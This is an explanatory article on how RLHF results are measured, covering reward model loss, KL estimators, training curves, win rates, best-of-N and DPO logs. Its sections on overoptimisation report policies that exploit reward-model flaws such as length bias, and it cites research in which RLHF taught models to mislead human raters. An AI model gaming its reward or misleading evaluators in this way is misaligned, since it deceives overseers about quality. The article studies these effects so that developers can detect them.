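# Evaluation metrics for RLHF: training curves, ROUGE, human side-by-side evaluation and LLM arbiters

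## What RLHF optimises and how its result can be measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. It suits tasks in which a good answer is easier to recognise than to define, such as summarising a text or replying to a worried user in the right tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern form of the method to 2017 experiments in which people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied RLHF to language models from 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text.

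The result of RLHF is also difficult to judge, because nobody can write down the right answer in advance. Developers commonly use four kinds of measurement: the curves that the training software logs, the word overlap between an output and a reference text (ROUGE), people's choices between two models' outputs, and a second language model's choices between them. These measurements can rank the same models differently because of what RLHF optimises.

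### From Reddit posts to a penalised reward

Much of the evidence about these metrics comes from one OpenAI project, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset of about 3 million posts to which the writers had added a short summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They filtered the dataset down to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and set aside about 5% for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

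Training began with supervised fine-tuning, which produced the starting model by teaching it to predict, token by token, the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. This training goal does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it teaches the model to copy bad summaries as well as good ones.

The team then collected 64,832 preference pairs. For each pair, hired labellers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The summaries came from the Reddit authors, several versions of the starting model and policies the team had already tuned.

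From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which gives any summary of a post a single score. It begins as a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and training pushes the score of the preferred summary above the score of its rival. The scores have a definite meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about choices between two options:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

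If two summaries have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time, and if one scores a point higher, they should prefer it 73% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. A training reward of 3 in one run is therefore not necessarily better than a reward of 2 in another run with a different reward model.

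The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy, which starts as a copy of the starting model, writes summaries, receives scores for them and shifts its probabilities towards the kinds of summary that score well. No reference summary is necessary at this stage, so the team could draw on a larger set of 287,790 posts. The reward for a summary y of a post x is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

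The full reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drift from the starting model. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of π/π_start, where π is the probability the policy gives the summary and π_start is the probability the starting model gives it. The main runs used a β of 0.05, so if the policy makes a summary 100 times as likely as the starting model did, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved. The final policies ended 18 nats (1.3B) and 14 nats (6.7B) from their starting models, so their average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

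The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the scores are most trustworthy. How much protection it gives depends on β. In theory, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.05, a summary that scores one point above another gains a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million, in relative probability. When β is small, a mistake in the reward model can therefore dominate the policy's choice of outputs.

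Developers can choose from several algorithms. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO clips the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive for large single updates. It also uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward against which each output is measured. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but replaces the value model's prediction with the average score of a group of outputs for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), tunes the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

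DPO works because the formula for the ideal policy can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy. Any policy implies a reward equal to β log(π/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two outputs for the same prompt.

These choices affect what a training log contains. A DPO run has no scores from a separate reward model to plot. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it elsewhere in the objective, so two curves labelled "reward" may not show the same quantity. Lambert also notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for training reasoning models turn off the KL penalty.

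### Training reward, human judgement and the real goal

It is easy to speak of "quality" as if it were one thing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three:

- The **training reward** is the score that the policy learns to maximise, usually from a reward model.
- The **human judgement** is what a person says about an output under normal conditions, with limited time and attention.
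- The **real goal** is what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale.

In the Reddit project, the real goal was a summary that faithfully conveys the post to someone who will never read it.

The training reward departs from human judgement because a reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. In the Reddit project, the reward model favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version about three quarters of the time, while the 6.7B reward model preferred it only about two thirds of the time.

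Human judgement can also depart from the real goal. Stiennon and colleagues mention an earlier project whose labellers rated the summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor, and Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could raise human approval of a model's answers while barely improving their correctness. This second gap is harder to notice because a reward model trained on people's choices also learns their blind spots. A policy that exploits one of them will improve on both the training reward and the human judgement, so the two metrics may agree because they share an error.

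### What each metric takes as input

Training curves use only data logged during the run, namely the reward model's scores for the policy's outputs and the KL divergence. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. In side-by-side evaluation, a person sees a prompt and one output from each of two models, then picks the better output. An LLM arbiter makes this choice in the person's place, given the same prompt and outputs and instructions on how to judge them.

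The reward curve tracks the training reward, side-by-side evaluation samples human judgement, and an LLM arbiter estimates what that judgement would have been. ROUGE measures resemblance to a reference text, so it is useful only to the extent that this resemblance correlates with those three quantities. None of the four metrics measures the real goal directly, although side-by-side evaluation comes closest when expert raters have plenty of time. A course by Google Cloud and DeepLearning.AI teaches all four and favours training curves and side-by-side evaluation over ROUGE because RLHF does not aim at resemblance to a reference.

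### Win rate, agreement rate, kappa and best-of-N

The **win rate** is the share of side-by-side comparisons that one model wins. In the Reddit project, labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, while a model ten times the size with only supervised fine-tuning won 43% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries. A win rate may change with the prompts, the opponent or the raters.

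Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make a strong theoretical case for the win rate. They set two conditions for any score of a model. For a single prompt and pair of outputs, the score should rise with the probability that people prefer the model's output. Across many prompts and outputs, it should weight each case by how often that case occurs. They prove that only the win rate, or a variant that rescales the preference probabilities before averaging them, meets both conditions.

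Average reward counts as one of these variants if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the raters' preferences, which is a demanding assumption. For example, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 77.8% of the time, but real raters may not. Even where the assumption holds, average reward and win rate can rank policies differently. If an opponent's outputs all score 0, a policy whose outputs all score 0.5 has an average reward of 0.5 and a win rate of 62%. Against the same opponent, a policy that scores 4 on 30% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest has a higher average reward, 0.85, but a win rate of only 56%. Win rate can therefore fall while average reward rises, even if the reward model has no flaws. The proof is about preferences, however, so a win rate still misses whatever the raters overlook.

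The **agreement rate** is the share of pairs on which two raters, or a rater and a metric, choose the same output. Two raters who pick at random agree on half the pairs. On one subset of the Reddit comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The rate depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are, so 70% could be excellent or poor. Labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers comparing two samples from the same policy, to about 85%, for the best labellers on easy pairs.

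**Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 85% agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters most when the labels are lopsided. If two raters each choose the first model's output 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.53.

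**Best-of-N** means sampling N outputs for a prompt and keeping the one that a metric scores highest. It needs no further training and depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it in the same way with a reward model or with ROUGE. The resulting KL divergence from the model that supplied the samples is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 nats for N = 64. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

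### Four tests for a metric

A metric that stands in for people should give higher scores to the outputs they prefer, and its agreement with people can be judged against how often they agree with each other. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7B starting model, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did.

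A metric also has to agree with labellers on the tuned model's own outputs, since those are what a developer needs to judge. RLHF changes how a model writes and removes many of the crude errors that make one output plainly worse than another. On pairs from the 6.7B policy, the same reward model's agreement with labellers dropped to 62.3%. Agreement among the labellers also fell, to about 60%, with a standard error of almost 6 points. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from the paired outputs being closer in quality, rather than from the metric being worse.

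A metric that agrees well with people on ordinary outputs can still fail under optimisation, which favours outputs that the metric overrates. To test for this, researchers can run best-of-N with increasing N, or reinforcement learning with decreasing β, and ask people at each step whether the outputs have improved. With enough optimisation, they may find overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

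The metrics also differ in the computation and labour they require. Training curves need no work beyond the run itself, though the run may take a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days. ROUGE takes almost no computation once the reference texts exist. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and the training set alone took thousands of labeller hours. Because of this expense, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs, although taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

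## Training curves: reward model loss, reward and divergence from the starting model

An RLHF run that uses PPO or GRPO produces training curves first for the reward model and then for the policy. The reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, so its curves behave like those of any supervised model. The policy's curves are harder to interpret because it generates its own training data.

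### Reward model loss and accuracy

For each preference pair, the reward model's loss is:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns a score gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. A model that gives both summaries in every pair the same score has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693, so a curve that stays near 0.69 means the model has learned nothing. A gap of 1 in favour of the preferred summary gives a loss of 0.313, and a gap of 3 gives 0.049.

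A gap of 3 in favour of the wrong summary gives a loss of 3.05. Because confident mistakes add so much to the loss, it can rise on held-out pairs while accuracy (the share of pairs that the model ranks as the labeller did) stays flat. In that case the model's score gaps have become too large, which makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward in the next stage.

Accuracy can't reach 100% if labellers disagree. In the Reddit project, two labellers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time. A reward model does best by picking the majority's favourite in every pair, and how often that matches a given labeller depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they agree 72% of the time and the best possible accuracy is also 72%. If every pair splits them 83 to 17, they still agree about 72% of the time, but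 the best possible accuracy is 83%. The actual limit is somewhere between 72% and 83%. By the same reasoning, the average loss on new pairs can't go below about 0.39, and a much lower loss on the training pairs suggests that the model has memorised labels.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs the developer holds out. The 6.7B reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained chose the original summary 97.2% of the time when the alternative was the same summary with the people's roles swapped. On pairs of news summaries, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time.

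Improvements in accuracy tend to be small. Doubling the number of preference pairs added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8. The order of the data and the scoring layer's random starting values also affected the results, so the team trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best. With 1,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a one-point difference between two reward models could easily be due to chance.

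### Reward before and after the penalty

The KL divergence from the starting model is zero when the RL stage begins. After that, the reward model's mean score and the reward after the KL penalty form separate curves. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular open-source implementation, lists both and recommends watching the penalised reward, which should keep rising because PPO maximises it.

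Suppose the mean score is 2.0, the KL divergence is 14 nats and β is 0.05. The penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, so the penalised reward is 1.3. If more training raises the score to 2.2 and the KL divergence to 20 nats, the penalty becomes 1.0 and the penalised reward falls to 1.2, a decline that the score alone would not show.

The score can also change for reasons that have little to do with quality. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any output without an end marker. With this penalty, an early jump in the score may only mean that the policy has learned to finish its summaries within the length limit.

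Reward model scores for different prompts aren't reliably comparable, because the model trains only on pairs of outputs for the same prompt. Adding 3 points to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. In Hugging Face's sample log, a summary of one Reddit post scores 3.92 and a summary of another scores 6.84, but this is not good evidence that the second summary is better. Some of the bumps in a reward curve come from the mix of prompts in each batch, so a comparison between two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from different points in the run) should use the same prompts for both.

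### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every text the policy could generate, so the software estimates it from sampled outputs. For each token in an output, it takes the log-probability under the policy and subtracts the log-probability under the starting model. It adds up these differences over the output, then averages the totals over many outputs.

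Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls this estimate k1. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can come out negative even though a true KL divergence never does. An alternative, k3, uses the ratio r = π_start/π:

k1 = −log r

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The extra term, r − 1, averages zero over the policy's own outputs, so k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is also never negative. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the starting model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. Then k1 is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while k3 is 0.193 and 0.095. Both pairs average 0.144, which is the true KL divergence, but the k3 values are much closer together.

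The difference is greatest when the policy has barely moved. In a test with two bell curves whose true divergence was 0.005, Schulman found that individual k1 values had a standard deviation 20 times the true figure, against 1.42 times for k3. With that much noise, a standard error of 10% requires 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. A k1 curve that dips below zero in the first few steps is therefore normal. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true figure, so the choice hardly mattered. Some code uses a third estimate, k2, which is half the square of log r. It was almost exact when the true divergence was 0.005 but 25% too high when it was 0.5.

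*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise in another way, by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one.

Logs may report KL divergence as a total over the whole response or as an average per token. For a 40-token summary, a total of 14 nats is 0.35 nats per token, and either number might be labeled "KL". PPO software often logs a second KL curve, which measures the divergence between the policy before and after an update. That curve should stay small throughout training, while the divergence from the starting model normally grows.

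These differences make fixed thresholds unreliable. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on RLHF, describes a gradual rise in KL divergence to between 2 and 5 as healthy and anything above 10 as an explosion, but notes that the ranges are illustrative. Both final policies in the Reddit project exceeded 10 (14 and 18 nats), yet labellers preferred their summaries to the posters' own. A sudden jump is more informative than the level, although Lambert's *Lecture 10* observes that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

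### When the penalty does not restrain the policy

A KL curve can be accurate even if the penalty isn't restraining the policy. To restrain it, the penalty has to produce the right gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. GRPO, unlike PPO, adds the KL estimate to the loss and differentiates it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that differentiating a KL estimate usually does not give the gradient of the KL divergence, even when the estimate is correct on average.

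Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradient for four combinations and then tested them by training 7B and 8B models on mathematics problems:

| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient correct on average? | Training in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

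The second combination adds k1 to the loss. The gradient of k1 averages exactly zero over the policy's own outputs, because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one. The term therefore adds noise to the updates without pulling the policy back toward the starting model, however large β is. In the tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at three of the four values of β, and Qwen2.5-7B at two.

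The combination with the correct gradient also gave the best results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Shah and colleagues rewarded the models for correct final answers, with no learned reward model, so these effects may differ in size in RLHF, but the mathematical result about the gradients still applies. If a KL curve keeps climbing after an increase in β, it makes sense to check where the code uses the KL estimate before increasing β again.

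Some recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples from 2026, both trained to carry out long tasks with tools. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so its developers set β to zero. They worried mainly that, during long tasks, the copy of the policy that generates outputs could drift from the copy being trained.

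The KL divergence from the starting model can still be useful to track when training doesn't penalize it. Lambert presents as healthy one run in which a 7B model was trained using GRPO with no KL penalty (a β of zero). The reward rose over about a million outputs, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Developers may have to log the divergence themselves, though, because Swift, a fine-tuning library, logs it only when β is above zero.

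### Entropy, output length and clipping

Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's next token is. It is 0.693 nats if two tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. It normally falls slowly during RL, as the policy concentrates on outputs that score well. A sudden fall towards zero means the policy now produces almost the same output every time. Hugging Face's software logs two versions of entropy. One is summed over each output, so it can rise just because the outputs have become longer.

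Output length is worth plotting because reward models often favour longer answers, as the one in the Reddit project did. The training algorithm can also lengthen outputs by itself, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that GRPO does so, especially for incorrect outputs. GRPO divides each output's advantage (its reward relative to the group average) by the output's length, so it discourages long wrong answers less strongly per token than short ones. With an advantage of −1, a 100-token answer gets a push of −0.01 per token, while a 500-token answer gets −0.002. The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. With standard GRPO, a rising length curve is weak evidence that a model is reasoning more thoroughly.

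The clipping curves show how far the policy moves within one batch. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from the same outputs, and each update changes the probabilities that the policy gives to the tokens in those outputs. The ratio of new to old probability should stay near 1, and the algorithm typically clips it at 0.8 and 1.2. Lambert considers clipping of 5–30% of tokens healthy, while more than 50% means the policy is changing too fast. If no tokens are clipped, the code may have a bug that makes it compare old probabilities with themselves, but a correct run that makes a single update per batch also has no clipping, because the ratio is always exactly 1.

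### Why the policy loss need not fall

In supervised learning the data stay the same, so a falling loss means that the model fits them better. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, explains why a falling loss doesn't show improvement in reinforcement learning. The policy generates new data after each round of updates, so the losses at steps 1,000 and 2,000 come from different data. The loss also doesn't measure performance. It is useful only for its gradient, which points towards higher reward at the policy's current parameters. Continuing to minimise the loss on a single batch would usually make the policy much worse.

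In GRPO, the loss can stay the same while the average reward rises. Suppose four answers to a prompt have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. At the first update from a batch, every probability ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage, or 0. Later in training, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average reward has risen to 0.75, but the advantages are now 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, which also average 0, so the loss at the first update is still 0.

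The policy still learns in both cases, because the gradient raises the probability of the answers with positive advantages and lowers the rest. For example, in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user's log has a loss of 0.0 next to a reward of 1.69 and a gradient of 0.098, so the model was still changing. If the code also adds a KL penalty to the loss, the first loss from each batch equals β times the KL estimate, and it tends to rise as the policy moves away from the starting model.

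Sources disagree about how to read the policy loss. Lambert's table of healthy curves has it decreasing, and Hugging Face's documentation describes it as an indication of how well the policy is performing. The arithmetic above supports OpenAI's view that developers should ignore the trend and look at average reward. A policy loss that rises sharply or turns into an error value is still a good reason to stop a run. The loss of PPO's value model, by contrast, should fall as that model's predictions improve.

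The size of the loss also depends on how the code averages over tokens. In an example from Lambert with a 5-token and a 10-token output, the loss is 2.35 if the code averages within each output first, 2.2 if it averages over all the tokens, and 1.65 if it divides by a fixed length of 10.

In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, because their advantages are all zero. According to a book chapter from Manning, an average reward of 1.0 on questions with a right answer means the training signal has disappeared and it is usually time to stop training. Swift logs the share of groups with identical rewards, which can reveal the problem earlier.

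### Two Llama 2 runs

The Google Cloud course includes the logs of two RLHF runs that tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to summarise Reddit posts. The first run used about 1% of the data. Its KL divergence started fairly high, drifted down and never settled, while its reward fluctuated without a trend. The instructor took this as a sign of underfitting, meaning that the model had learned very little. The early fall in KL divergence supports this, since a policy that is learning normally moves away from the starting model.

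The second run used the full dataset, and both curves rose and then levelled off. Its settings were:

- 10,000 training steps for the reward model and 10,000 for the policy
- a learning-rate multiplier of 1.0 for the reward model and 0.2 for the policy
- a β of 0.1, the default
- an instruction to summarise each post in less than 50 words

The comparison shows the difference between a run that is learning and one that isn't. It isn't a clean test of how much data RLHF needs, because the second run came out of a series of experiments with the settings. The course also plots a reward model's loss, which fell and then stayed flat for much of training. The instructor suggested using fewer steps next time.

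A reward curve that levels off is harder to interpret. The course presents a plateau as the ideal end to the curve, while Lambert's table lists it among the unhealthy signs. Both can be right, depending on when and why the curve flattens. A plateau near the end may mean that the policy has reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty. It may also come from the learning rate, which many runs reduce during training. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, lowered theirs steadily, and smaller steps flatten the curve whether or not the policy could still improve. An early plateau is more worrying, and Lambert notes that the cause is often noise that only larger batches can remove.

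KL divergence can also level off by design. Lambert describes how the first RLHF experiments on language models set a target for KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it. If the divergence was too high, β grew by up to 2% per step, and if it was too low, β shrank. In such a run, a flat KL curve only means that the adjustment is working, so β is the more informative curve. If β keeps growing, the reward is pulling the policy away from the starting model more and more strongly.

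### Curves from a DPO run

For each preference pair, DPO software computes the implied reward, β log(π/π_start), of each output and logs the difference, called the margin. It also logs accuracy, the share of pairs where the preferred output has the higher implied reward. The loss is −log σ(margin), the same formula as for a reward model. It starts at 0.693 because the policy is still identical to the starting model, so every margin is zero.

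DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so its loss should fall. According to *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to monitoring these runs, the margin should also increase. But the margin only measures the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Suppose β is 0.1 and both outputs start with a log-probability of −40. After some training, the preferred output is at −42 and the rejected one is at −55. Their implied rewards are −0.2 and −1.5, so the margin is 1.3 and the loss has dropped to 0.24. The policy also ranks the pair correctly, yet the preferred output is only 14% as likely as it was at the start.

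The lost probability may go to outputs that no labeller ever saw, so a DPO log should include the log-probability of the preferred output as well as the margin. A moderate fall in that log-probability isn't necessarily harmful, since the probability might go to other good answers, but you can't tell from the curves whether it went to good answers or bad ones. Lambert describes one remedy, which is to add a term to the loss that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred text likely in absolute terms.

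Margins are also hard to compare between runs, because β is part of the formula. A margin of 1 means the policy has changed the relative log-probability of the two outputs by 10 nats if β is 0.1, but only by 2 nats if β is 0.5. Since DPO doesn't generate any outputs during training, none of these curves measures the quality of what the policy writes, and the developer has to sample from the policy to assess that.

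### Choosing checkpoints to test

Curves are most useful for catching broken runs early. Noticing a reward that never rises, a KL divergence stuck at zero or an entropy that drops sharply can save days of computation. Curves can't catch everything, however. Lambert warns of silent bugs that let a run continue while the model learns the wrong thing, such as code that attaches the reward to the wrong token or trains on the blank padding after an output. Reading a few outputs at regular intervals is a quick extra check, and Hugging Face's software logs some by default.

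Curves can also help a developer decide which checkpoints to evaluate. The one with the highest reward isn't always the best, since reward can keep rising while quality falls. Directly comparing outputs from several checkpoints at different KL divergences is safer. Hugging Face compared outputs in this way to confirm that its PPO example had worked. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the tuned 1B model had a win rate of 64.7%, against 33.0% for the starting model.

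Because reward scales are arbitrary, the curves can't be used to rank runs that used different reward models. Even a shared zero point, such as the average score of the human-written summaries, does not give the scores a common unit. Two reward models could rank every pair of outputs identically, but with the second model's scores twice as large. The same policy would then get a reward of 2 from the first and 4 from the second. The same β would also be half as strong relative to the second model's rewards, so training against the two models would produce different policies.

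A developer could score both policies' outputs with one of the two reward models, but this favors the policy trained against that model. A third reward model would be fairer, although it may share the others' mistakes if all three were trained on the same labels.

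## When the reward curve rises and quality falls

A run can have a rising reward, a smooth KL curve and no bugs, and still end with a worse policy than it had halfway through. The usual cause is overoptimisation. Every reward model overrates some outputs, and training makes those outputs more likely in the same way as good ones.

### How optimisation finds a score's mistakes

Suppose a model can write only three summaries of a post:

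| Summary | Starting probability | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 19.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

The reward model makes one mistake, on a summary that turns up once in a thousand samples. A test of its accuracy on random pairs would probably miss this mistake, because only about one pair in 500 includes the bad summary.

Best-of-N returns the bad summary whenever at least one of the N samples is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. It returns the ordinary summary only if all N samples are ordinary, which has probability 0.8^N, and the good one in all other cases.

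| N | Ordinary | Good | Bad | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 58.6% | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.0% | 77.4% | 22.6% | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

Up to about N = 16, the score rises mostly because good summaries replace ordinary ones, so quality rises too. After that, almost no ordinary summaries are left to replace, so the score can keep rising only if bad summaries replace good ones.

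Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem. At β = 0.35, the ideal policy (starting probabilities times e^(r/β), rescaled) writes the good summary 76% of the time and the bad one 7%, for an average quality of 0.69. At β = 0.1, it writes the bad summary 99% of the time. The size of the scoring error matters here, whereas best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the bad summary scored 1.1 instead of 2, the best-of-N results would be the same, but the policy at β = 0.1 would write it only about 1% of the time.

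Some errors in the reward score don't make quality fall. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, and random noise wastes optimisation effort but doesn't reverse progress. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analysed the case where the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, and quality keeps rising with further optimisation.

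Quality can fall while reward rises only if the reward model increasingly overrates the policy's outputs as training continues. Gao and colleagues think this mostly happens when those outputs no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

### A test with human judges

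Stiennon and colleagues tested this on the Reddit task with an earlier 1.3B reward model, trained on about three quarters of the labels they eventually collected. They used PPO at several values of β to train policies with different amounts of optimisation, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. With this reward model, a β of 0.10 gave a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19.0. The most heavily optimised policy reached about 250 nats.

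A reward model's scores imply a win rate, which the team compared with people's choices. With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, the actual win rate lagged behind the prediction and then fell. Eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The overoptimised summaries were long, poor and full of quirks, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

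A developer who had only the reward curve would have chosen one of the worst policies. Because people judged the outputs, this is the most direct evidence of overoptimisation in RLHF, but it covers a few policies on one task. It also doesn't give a safe KL limit that developers can reuse, since the project's final 1.3B policy did well at 18 nats against a later reward model.

### Length bias and other mistakes

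The clearest weakness that a policy could exploit in the Reddit reward models was a bias towards length. When an improving edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time (an appendix table gives 76.2% and 66.0%). When the improving edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost the same, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model. A policy trained on these scores has too little incentive to cut unnecessary words.

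Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time, probably because many of the posts it was trained on do ask for advice. The 6.7B model preferred it only about 25% of the time.

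Labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries within the 48-token limit, so when the length curve rises together with the reward, part of the improvement may be real. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B policy and its starting model. Correcting for length lowered the policy's win rate against the posters' summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of DPO and similar methods, found that correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

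### Where the fitted curves peak

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge, so that they could draw precise curves without paying for human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured quality with the gold model, not with human judges.

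The team plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted well, where a and b are constants that differ between the methods:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). Quality therefore peaks at a KL divergence of a²/(4b²), with a gold score of a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

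For RL, the slope is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a value of b·e^(a/b − 1). The gain disappears at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The decline is more gradual than with best-of-N.

The RL peak is sensitive to small changes in b. With invented constants a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, quality peaks at 28 nats with a gold score of 1.59. Lowering b to 0.25 moves the peak to 81 nats and raises the score there to 2.26. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so a better reward model can allow much more optimisation.

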